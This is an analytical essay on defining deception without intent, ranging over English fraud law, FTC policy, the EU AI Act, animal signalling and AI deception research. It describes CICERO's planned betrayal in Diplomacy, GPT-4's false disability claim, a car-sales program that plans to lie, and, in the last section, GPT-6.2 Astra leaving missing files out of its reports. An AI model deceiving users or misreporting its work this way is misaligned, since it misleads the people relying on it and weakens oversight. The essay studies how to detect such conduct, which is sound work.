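Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that sceptical agents are prone to deceive themselves and to help others deceive them. But self-deception is hard to make sense of under their definition. If agent a is both the deceiver and the target, then a must believe that p is false while intending to make itself believe that p is true. A bad singer may well want to believe that they sing beautifully, but to carry out the deception they would have to remember the truth in order to hide it while also forgetting it in order to be fooled.

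Mahon presents the traditional definition as covering only the deception of others, which avoids the problem of self-deception. Philosophers who want to include self-deception have proposed solutions. Donald Davidson thought that a person's mind could be divided, which keeps contradictory beliefs apart. Alfred Mele argued that most self-deception isn't intentional. On Mele's account, the singer's wish leads them to remember the compliments, forget the winces and end up believing something false.

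If Mele is right and self-deception is literally deception, then deception doesn't require intent. But the term "self-deception" may not be literal. Just as a self-taught pianist need not have given any lessons, a self-deceived singer need not have carried out a deception. The example therefore gives only a little support to the view that intent is unnecessary.

The deceiver and the target can also be the same person at different times. Someone who is always late for the train may set the bedroom clock ten minutes fast, hoping to forget about it by morning. If the trick works, they have deceived their later self. This fits the working definition well, with catching the train as the ulterior goal.

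Sceptical Ivan doesn't fit any of these accounts. He doesn't intend to fool himself, and in the model he wants to know whether the car is safe, not to believe that it is. He is mistaken because he has a bad rule for dealing with people he distrusts. He would be a better example of self-deception if he had already fallen in love with the BMW and called Donald a liar for that reason.

### Accountability for unintended deception

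In the handbook that Castagna and colleagues edited, Sarkadi argues that models of deception should represent unintended deception because it is "critical for accountability". People need to be able to tell whether an agent that can deceive is responsible for what happens after it speaks. Of the three models Sarkadi compares there, only the 2019 model represents unintended deception.

In the run with the sceptical Ivan, an investigator would have to inspect what Donald predicted before he answered to tell whether he deceived Ivan. Someone who knew only the result would find a dealer who wanted a sale and a buyer with a convenient false belief, and might reasonably suspect deception. A transcript would show that Donald told the truth, but this would not clear him, since Pavel told the truth as well. The program's reasoning shows that Donald expected the true answer to put Ivan off, so Donald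 did not deceive him.

The same reasoning also contains a plan to lie, which Donald dropped because it would probably fail. He will lie to the next customer who trusts him enough. An owner who learned this would have good reason to take the program out of service, even though it had not yet deceived anyone. Accountability for an agent therefore can't depend only on whether it deceived someone in a particular conversation.

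Responsibility may also lie with a designer. Suppose a designer keeps failed inspection reports out of a program's database so that the program will sincerely tell every customer that their car is safe. The program deceives nobody, but the working definition can count the designer as the deceiver, because the designer intentionally uses the program to make customers believe something the designer knows is false. If the reports are missing because nobody remembered to load them, there is no deceiver. Customers still have unsafe cars, and a definition based on intent gives the company no reason to be more careful.

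### Recklessness and negligence in English law

In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords, then the highest court in England, had to decide how far carelessness counts as fraud. In 1883 the directors of a Plymouth tramway company issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. But it also needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent for all but certain parts of the tramways, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

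Lord Herschell, who gave the main judgment, held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it:

- knowing that it is false,
- without believing that it is true, or
- recklessly, without caring whether it is true or false.

He thought recklessness was a case of speaking without belief, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't genuinely believe it. "Reckless" means something different in the 2019 model, where a reckless Donald knows he is lying and is careless only about the risk of failure.

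Fraud in this sense is wider than the working definition, because the speaker need not believe that the statement is false. Like Carson's definition of deception, it can cover Michael's baseless assurance that the bridge is safe, if Gertrude suffers a loss by relying on it.

In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (Court of Appeal, 1885), Lord Justice Cotton said that the person suing must still show that the defendants intended people to act on their statements. But the defendants need not have wanted to harm anyone. Lord Herschell held that motive is immaterial once fraud is proved. An ulterior goal therefore matters even less in fraud than in the working definition, apart from the aim of getting people to act.

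Lord Herschell quotes Lord Selborne as saying that the law treats people as intending the natural consequences of their acts. A court that follows this approach has less need to distinguish false beliefs that a speaker intended to cause from those the speaker only foresaw.

Negligence was the main issue in Peek's case. The Court of Appeal had found the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for what they said. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that an honest belief is not fraudulent even if the grounds for it are poor. One director, a barrister, had assumed the Board would consent because it had seen the plans and not objected. Another thought the Board couldn't refuse if the company met its reasonable requirements. Both were wrong, but the trial judge had found them honest. A general who reported to the Board on the tramway had made the same mistake.

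Carelessness can still be evidence of fraud. If a belief has no reasonable basis, a court may conclude that the speaker never held it. Lord Herschell added that someone who had "shut his eyes to the facts" would be as fraudulent as a liar. This would include a dealer who suspects that a car has failed its inspection and deliberately avoids reading the results.

Lord Herschell saw merit in making company directors legally responsible for careless statements in a prospectus. But he thought Parliament should do this, and that "blurring the distinction between carelessness and fraud" would do harm. This is a good reply to the argument from victims, because a legislature can protect people like Ivan by creating a duty of care, without calling every careless speaker a deceiver.

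### "Likely to mislead" in US consumer protection

US consumer-protection policy uses "deception" without requiring either intent or success. Under a Federal Trade Commission policy statement (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or buys. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone formed a false belief.

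The test doesn't cover unreasonable misunderstandings. In the FTC's example, a few people may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a bakery doesn't deceive them by using the name. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, however. The standard also varies with the audience, so the FTC judges an advertisement aimed at terminally ill people by its likely effect on an ordinary member of that group, who may be especially open to exaggerated claims of a cure.

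The test also covers true statements. The label on Listerine mouthwash had the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC found that this arrangement conveyed that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds, which was false. It reached this conclusion from the label, without having to establish what anyone at the company intended.

The FTC still uses a seller's intent as evidence. It presumes that an interpretation of a claim is reasonable if the seller intended it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller intended to make it. This makes sense because sellers usually know their customers and don't pay for messages they expect to have no effect.

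The FTC also treats advertising claims without a reasonable basis as deceptive. Most factual claims in advertisements imply that the advertiser has some grounds for them, so a company without any grounds gives a false impression of itself. The company is like the dealer who calls a Renault fast without knowing anything about it. Under the working definition, the dealer deceives the buyer about himself only if he intends to, while the FTC doesn't require intent.

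The table compares the standards for a dealer whose car is unsafe. It assumes that the dealer wants the buyer to act on his answer, and that the buyer does so and loses money:

| What the dealer says | Working definition | *Derry v Peek* | FTC policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's safe", believing that it isn't | Deception | Fraud | Deceptive |
| "It's safe", without caring whether it is | Not deception about the car, but perhaps about himself | Fraud | Deceptive |
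| "It's safe", which he honestly but carelessly believes | Not deception | Not fraud | Deceptive |
| "It's not safe", expecting the buyer to believe him, but the buyer believes the opposite | Not deception | Not fraud, because the statement is true | Probably not deceptive, because a reasonable buyer would not conclude that the car is safe |

The last row is Donald's unintended deception. He would probably pass even the FTC's standard, under which intent is mostly irrelevant, because Ivan's reaction is unreasonable. That reason has nothing to do with Donald's state of mind. The careless dealer in the row above matters much more for deciding whether to require intent, because the standards give different results for him and such dealers are presumably common.

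The standards differ partly because they serve different purposes. A finding of fraud condemns a person, and one of the judges in *Derry v Peek* was glad to clear "five men of good character" of the charge. The FTC's test is meant to protect buyers, who can be misled by a company in which no employee has lied.

### "The objective, or the effect" in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems whose subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting how people behave. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones by amendment.

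The ban still applies in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, but according to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, it did not roll back anything already in force. It added two prohibitions to Article 5, which, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), apply from 2 December 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* state that intent is "not a necessary requirement". They define deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice. An AI system may fall under the ban even if no human meant it to deceive anyone, for example if it learned deceptive techniques during training because they improved its performance.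 A regulator would not have to settle whether the system itself had intentions. When the European Commission (2025) published the guidelines that February, it noted that they are not binding and that the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so causing a false belief is not enough. A program that sold unsafe cars by calling them safe could meet these conditions. Donald's answer to the sceptical Ivan probably would not, because it was true and would not have misled most people. However, the guidelines note that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it, so a program that sold cars by Bob's method of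 choosing true facts would not be exempt merely because it never lied.

The Commission treats "hallucinations", false statements that a generative AI system produces through a technical flaw, more leniently. A system that produces them incidentally may not count as using deceptive techniques, especially if its provider has told users about its limitations and built in suitable safeguards. The system must also not be intended for or used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely. The provider need not have intended to deceive, but a careless provider may lose this leniency. In *Derry v Peek*, by contrast, carelessness alone did not make the directors liable.

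## Definitions that replace intent with function or effect

The FTC and the European Union can judge conduct by its effects because they want to protect people from harm, whatever its cause. Biologists leave intent out of their definitions because they study deception in animals that probably can't intend anything. Some of these definitions also apply to AI systems whose intentions are in doubt.

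### Deception in fireflies

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly over a meadow. When a *Photinus* female on the ground answers with the right flash, the male comes down and they mate. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, can give the same answer, and they eat the males that come down.

Biologists routinely call it deception when one firefly misleads another. The working definition excludes this case because it requires an intention to cause a false belief, and a firefly presumably has no beliefs about what another firefly believes. But a definition without intent still has to separate deception from error, because a monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the alarm call misleads its group without deceiving it.

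The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki (2005) use the signaller's benefit to draw this line. On their definition, deception occurs when:

- a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller,
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and
- X is not the case.

Here Y is the flash and X is "a *Photinus* female is waiting". The male's response would be appropriate if she were there, but she isn't, and the predator benefits by eating him.

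These conditions handle a lucky mistake less well. If the monkey's companions run from the imaginary leopard and leave their fruit behind, the caller benefits from an honest error. The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoids this problem by requiring a systematic benefit. In his account, as Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. Such a signal is deceptive if sending it systematically benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Skyrms measures benefit and harm against what each side would have got if the receiver had known the truth.

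Suppose, for illustration, that of every 100 places where a male might land, four have a *Photinus* female, one has a *Photuris* female and the rest have neither. Suppose also that females of both kinds always answer his flash.

1. Before any answer, the probability that a given place holds a mate is 0.04.
2. An answering flash must come from one of five females, four of whom are mates. The probability of a mate rises to 0.8.
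3. Suppose mating is worth 10 to the male and being eaten costs him 20. Coming down is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so males who respond to the flash do better than males who ignore it.
4. This time the flash came from a *Photuris* female. It has made a false state twenty times more probable, she gets a meal, and he would have stayed away if he had known.

Skyrms measures the information that a signal m carries about a state q as log₂(P(q|m) / P(q)), where P(q|m) is the probability of q given the signal. For the false state "a mate is here", this is log₂(0.8 / 0.04), or about 4.3 bits. The calculation uses probabilities from the male's standpoint, but it doesn't require him to have beliefs, because Skyrms wanted an account that would apply even to bacteria.

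### From benefit to function

Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte (2018), in *Deception: a functional account*, object to defining deception by who gains from it. People tell lies that help the listener, and sometimes lies that harm the liar. Artiga and Paternotte found no real equivalents in other species, so they invented hypothetical cases. In one, a few members of a group become able to spot an elusive predator and warn the others with the existing alarm call for a different predator. The others flee in a way suited to the wrong predator, which is still better than staying put, but the caller becomes easier to catch.

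Fallis and Lewis reply that the caller's genes still benefit because its relatives survive, and that Skyrms's notion of benefit was broad enough to include this. This seems right for animals, but it doesn't help with a person who harms their own interests by lying to a stranger. Fallis and Lewis accept that a framework of costs and benefits may not capture such cases.

Artiga and Paternotte also point out that some deceivers send no signals. A stick insect looks like a twig and, like a twig, sends no signal. They therefore define something as deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to keep another organism from acquiring information, and it has that result. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

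Artiga and Paternotte's definition covers people as well as fireflies, because functions can come from someone's intention or from natural selection. When Donald lies about the BMW, his answer has the function of misinforming Ivan because Donald meant it to. The answer has no such function when a cautious Donald tells the truth and Ivan doesn't believe him, so this "unintended deception" is not deception under either their definition or the working definition. Unlike the working definition, theirs also excludes failed attempts.

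Because functions depend on history, the first *Photuris* female to give the *Photinus* flash would not have deceived anyone. She would still have eaten the male, but selection had not yet favored the flash for misleading males. Artiga and Paternotte accept this result for a similar case, in which a sudden mutation makes part of a population misuse an existing signal, and they compare that case to a collective error. The result is awkward because an observer could not distinguish the first female's behavior from that of later females, which do deceive.

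A critic could also say that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire functions, because their targets keep evolving defences. Artiga and Paternotte answer that recent selection is enough to give a trait a function. Some male scorpion flies imitate females to get food from other males. This imitation has never spread through the whole species, but it is clearly an adaptation.

### People who mislead without knowing it

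Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, applies the functional account to people who have no intention to mislead. He separates the result of a behaviour from its function. The function of a predatory firefly's flash is to mislead males, and the result is that she gets food. A person may also intend the result of a behaviour without knowing its function. Krstić calls such a person deceptive, and uses "deceitful" for someone who intends to mislead.

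In Renaissance Venice, for example, some women used an extract of the plant belladonna to widen their pupils, because people thought large pupils beautiful. According to more recent research, people's pupils grow largest when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating, and men are most attracted to women with large pupils. Krstić infers that the extract worked by giving men the false impression that the woman was aroused. The women, who couldn't have known this, wanted to look attractive and achieved it by misleading people.

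The example depends on one explanation of why men like large pupils. Even if that explanation is correct, a man may find the woman beautiful without forming any belief about her arousal, and then it is hard to say what he is wrong about. Krstić's middle-aged television host is a clearer case. He wears make-up to look younger because he thinks the job demands it, and viewers form a false belief about his age. Krstić says that the host may never infer that he is misleading them. Under the working definition, he deceives them only if he does infer this and wants them to be wrong.

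Krstić considers the objection that this argument is circular, since he uses the cases to support the theory and the theory to show that the cases are deception. He replies that rival theories of animal deception also classify the cases as deception. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because someone who thinks human deception requires intent already denies that theories of animal deception settle what counts as deception in people, so agreement among those theories won't persuade them.

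The account handles self-deception better. A bad singer who remembers compliments and forgets listeners' winces need not intend to fool themselves. But if the habit persists because it misleads them and so spares them anxiety, their mistake is not accidental. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, develops this idea into a single account of deception in animals, between people and within one person.

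### Whether these definitions count too much

Fallis and Lewis think that Skyrms was right to define a deceptive signal as a misleading one that benefits its sender, but wrong about which signals mislead. They illustrate his analysis with a game from his book, which they retell as a story about a simple animal species. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers, and a male can't tell which kind he has met. He has to choose where to mate. In each cell below, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's:

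| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. When an amphibious female sends hers, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2. She is not terrestrial, so the signal misinforms the male. He now expects 8 from the beach and 5 from either of the other places, so he chooses the beach. If he had known her type, she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. Instead she gets 10 and he gets 8, so by Skyrms's analysis she has deceived him.

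But her signal amounts to "I am either terrestrial or amphibious", which is true. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, argues that such supposedly deceptive signals only leave receivers less well informed than they could have been. In this game, the signal raises the probability of the truth from 1/3 to 1/2. Males who follow the signals get an average payoff of about 8.7, while the best that males who ignore them can average is 6.7, by always choosing the water. It is strange to call the signals deceptive when males do better by following them.

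This objection is persuasive, but it isn't obvious how to fix the definition. If a signal did not count as misleading when it also made the truth more probable, the predatory firefly would be excused, because her flash raises the probability of a predator from 0.01 to 0.2, the same twentyfold increase as for a mate. Males also do better on average by responding to flashes than by ignoring them. The two cases have much the same structure, but only the firefly's looks like deception.

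*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte 2023) offers a way to separate the two cases. Under its revised definition, a deceptive trait has the function of causing a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else, called the model. The predator's flash copies a *Photinus* female's flash and causes the same representation of a mate that a real one would, but this time the representation is false. The amphibious female has not copied a signal that means "terrestrial", because both kinds of female share a signal that means "one or the other".

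This works only if the male firefly's state doesn't mean "a mate or a predator". Artiga and Paternotte recognise that they need a theory of content that rules this out, and they favour one based on function. On that theory, the state represents a mate because the male's response evolved by leading to mates. But in the game, going to the beach works with both kinds of female, so there is no reason to say the signal represents only one.

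The revision also answers an objection about monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike and both taste unpleasant. When a bird sees a monarch's wings, the probability that it has found a viceroy goes up, which counts as misinformation on Skyrms's notion. Artiga and Paternotte reply that the wings leave the bird unable to tell which butterfly it has found but do not make it wrong about anything. They count producing or maintaining a false representation as deception, but no longer count merely preventing a true one. The working definition also excludes cases where the target only fails to learn something.

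The drawback of the revision is that it requires fireflies and moths to represent the world, if only in a very undemanding sense. Skyrms's account was appealing partly because it didn't require this.

### Systematic false beliefs in AI systems

In the survey *AI Deception*, Peter Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" by a system pursuing something other than the truth. They designed the definition so that an AI system could meet it without literally having beliefs or goals. They argue that what matters for reducing risk is whether a system behaves in ways we would call deceptive in a person.

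Their clearest example is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and conquest. Meta had tried to train it to be largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, and then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was relying on this promise, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. The order of the messages rules out the explanation that CICERO promised sincerely and changed its plans later.

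The word "systematic" excludes isolated errors, much as "systematically" does in Skyrms's account. The other condition is less clear. In the body of the survey, Park and colleagues say that the system produces false beliefs "as a means" to some other outcome. England's false belief was a means to CICERO's attack. But they also count imitation as deception, as when a language model trained on human text repeats the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis. The reader's false belief is a side effect that doesn't help the model imitate people, since the model would write the same sentence if nobody read it.

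In an appendix, they describe the connection more loosely, saying that the false beliefs are "systematically related" to an outcome involved in the system's training or functioning. This wording covers imitation, but also photocopiers. A photocopier that copies a leaflet full of medical errors will reliably produce false beliefs, because its function is to copy the leaflet whether or not it is true. The stricter wording avoids this result but excludes some of the survey's own examples.

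Park and colleagues also answer people who doubt that AI systems have minds. Some philosophers think that having a belief or a goal means behaving in suitably complex ways, and on that view some current systems may have both. Others say that a language model only plays roles. They answer that it can then learn to play deceptive roles. Critics also say that a model only predicts the next word. Park and colleagues reply that some predictions lead people to true beliefs and others to false ones, and that researchers can test which do which. These replies support studying the behaviour under any theory of mind, but they don't show that every such pattern should be called deception.

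### Belief and intention defined by behaviour

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, at Imperial College London, also began with a definition that mentions neither belief nor intention. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022) defines an incentive to deceive. Roughly, one agent has an incentive to deceive a second about a fact if the first has a reason to influence the second's choice only because the second can't observe the fact, and the second chooses differently from how it would if it could observe it.

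One of their examples shows how broad the definition is. An AI has to report whether a diamond is in a vault, and its designers reward it only for accuracy. It gives the location in coordinates too precise for the human operator to understand, so the operator has to guess. Under the definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the operator, even though its report is accurate and the operator has merely learned nothing. Ward and colleagues call this deception as a side effect. They describe the definition's generality as both a strength and a weakness, since a guarantee that a system isn't deceptive in this sense would rule out a great deal.

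A year later, they put belief and intention back. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define both by behaviour in a causal model, which represents how the agents' choices and the state of the world affect one another:

- An agent believes p if it acts as though it knows p is true, and would have acted differently if it had known p was false.
- An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting. If the effect had already been in place, the agent would have done something else.

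In their main example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender knows which, and can defend or retreat. An attacker sees this choice, but not the defender's strength, and decides whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 point for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

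In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only a defender who retreats. A weak defender gets 2 points by defending, because the attacker leaves it alone, and would get only 1 by retreating. Since every defender defends, the attacker can't tell from this which ones are weak. Leaving them alone earns it 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for attacking.

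Let p be "the defender is strong". Ward and colleagues say that a weak defender deceives the attacker because three conditions hold:

1. The defender intends to bring about the attacker's decision. If the attacker were never going to attack, a weak defender would retreat and get 3 points. It defends only to prevent an attack.
2. The attacker believes p, and p is false. The attacker behaves as it would if it knew the defender was strong, and would attack if it knew the defender was weak.
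3. The defender does not believe p. It would defend whether p were true or false, so its behaviour fails the second half of the test for belief.

On Skyrms's account, by contrast, the weak defender doesn't deceive the attacker. The probability that the defender is strong is 0.9 both before and after it defends, so defending carries no information and can't misinform. The definition by Ward and colleagues seems better here, because the weak defender has kept the attacker from finding out the truth, and the attacker acts on a false assumption as a result.

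The table compares the working definition with theirs:

| | Working definition | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the deceiver intends | That the target believe p | That the target make a certain decision |
| What the deceiver believes | That p is false | Anything except p |
| What happens to the target | Nothing need happen | The target believes p, and p is false |
| Ulterior goal | Required | No separate condition, though the target's decision often plays this part |

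The difference over intention is the most important. Suppose an honest dealer offers Ivan a test drive in order to sell him the BMW. Ivan enjoys the drive and has also seen the old poster that wrongly ranks the car as the safest in its class, so he decides to buy. The dealer knows the car isn't the safest but doesn't know that Ivan has seen the poster. The dealer intended Ivan to buy, Ivan has a false belief that affected his decision, and the dealer doesn't share that belief. Taken as written, the three conditions make the dealer a deceiver, but the working definition doesn't, because the dealer never intended Ivan to believe anything about rankings.

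Ward and colleagues plainly don't want this result. In one of their examples, a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another submarine, which receives a garbled message and forms a false belief. They say this is not deception because the sender didn't intend the false belief. If the first condition required that intention, it would exclude the honest dealer too.

Their condition on the deceiver's belief is wider than the working definition's, so Michael, who has no idea whether the bridge is safe, can deceive Gertrude about it. A tennis umpire who mistakenly calls a ball in deceives nobody, because the umpire believes the call. But suppose a dealer wrongly thinks a car is safe, tells a buyer so, and would have said so whatever he thought. His answer doesn't depend on what he thinks, so by the behavioural test he doesn't believe the car is safe, and under their definition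 he deceives the buyer. A fuller model could avoid this by including another choice that depends on the car's safety, such as whether he lets his children ride in it.

The behavioural test also treats belief as all or nothing. The attacker leaves defenders alone when 90 per cent of them are strong and would do the same at 60 per cent, so in both cases it counts as believing that they are strong. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this may be less precise than using degrees of belief, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

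### The lesson of the ape-language studies

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of much of the evidence that AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They think research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

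In the best-known anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Admirers took this as an invented name for the swan, but Washoe might have been signing about the water and then the bird, and a single episode can't show which.

The same caution applies to Park and colleagues' account of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. It got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision disability, and they say that its goal was to trick someone. The claim was false, but one exchange can't establish what the model would have done if the person hadn't asked whether it was a robot, or if the truth had worked as well. Park and colleagues also call CICERO "an expert liar", although their definition was meant to avoid claims about what a system has in mind.

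The sceptics are right about the standard of evidence, and it also applies to definitions without intent, which still need more than anecdotes to establish a pattern. "Systematic" is a claim about rates, so it needs a comparison. For CICERO, this would mean comparing how often its messages were false when it was about to attack the recipient with how often they were false when it left the recipient alone. A functional claim needs evidence about why the behaviour persists.

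But poor evidence of scheming doesn't show that a system is harmless. England lost the North Sea whether or not CICERO intended to deceive. Sceptics can accept that and still object to describing CICERO's behaviour in terms that suggest a hidden plan.

### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as the older model on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests.

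Suppose a user asks GPT-6.2 Astra to summarise a year of sales from twelve monthly files. The June file is missing. The model summarises the other eleven and doesn't mention June, so the user assumes that the summary covers the whole year. Whether this is deception depends on the definition, and each definition calls for different evidence:

| Definition | When the omission is deceptive | Evidence needed |
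|---|---|---|
| Working definition | The model knows June is missing and intends the user to think it is included, for some further goal | Signs of such a plan in the model's reasoning or internal activity |
| Skyrms | The summary makes complete data seem more probable, and such summaries systematically benefit the model at users' expense | Users' estimates before and after reading, and some measure of benefit, such as reward in training |
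| Artiga and Paternotte, Krstić | Training favoured such omissions because they misled someone | A comparison of how training rewarded reports with and without the omission, and why |
| Park and colleagues | Such omissions regularly cause false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth | Rates over many tasks, users' resulting beliefs, and a link to an outcome such as approval |
| Ward and colleagues | The model omits June to get the user to accept the summary, and the user wrongly believes it is complete | Tests in which the user already knows about June, or has already agreed to accept a partial summary |

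OpenAI found that the omissions became more frequent in two tests. This is initial evidence for a pattern, but it doesn't show what any user came to believe. A test of effect like the FTC's would require only that the omission was likely to mislead a reasonable user about something that mattered to them. MASK and the Bullshit Index would be little help, because both are designed to assess what a model claims, not what it leaves out.

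The training comparison could show whether training rewarded misleading the graders or only brevity. Suppose graders who didn't know about the missing files gave higher marks to reports that didn't mention them, while graders who did know gave those reports lower marks. Training with the first group would then have rewarded the omission because it misled them, which is close to what happened with the firefly's flash. If both groups preferred the shorter reports, training would have rewarded brevity, and the false beliefs would be a by-product. The functional definitions would then no longer apply, though the looser version of Park and colleagues' definition still might.

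The tests suggested by Ward and colleagues' definition don't require access to the training records. A researcher could run the same task with a user who has promised to accept whatever the model can produce. If the model still left out June just as often, it probably wasn't doing so to get its work accepted. If it mentioned June only to users who had made the promise, that would be fairly good evidence that it otherwise omitted June to gain acceptance. Applying the working definition would also require knowing whether the model meant to influence what the user believed, but in this case it is hard to see how the omission could win acceptance any other way.

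OpenAI also reported that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when instructed to, but it doesn't explain why they had left obstacles out before. A model that had misjudged what users wanted to know would start mentioning missing files, but so might a model that had been hiding that files were missing and now expected to be marked down for it. Testers could try to distinguish these cases by keeping the instructions the same and varying whether the model has reason to think anyone will check for the file.
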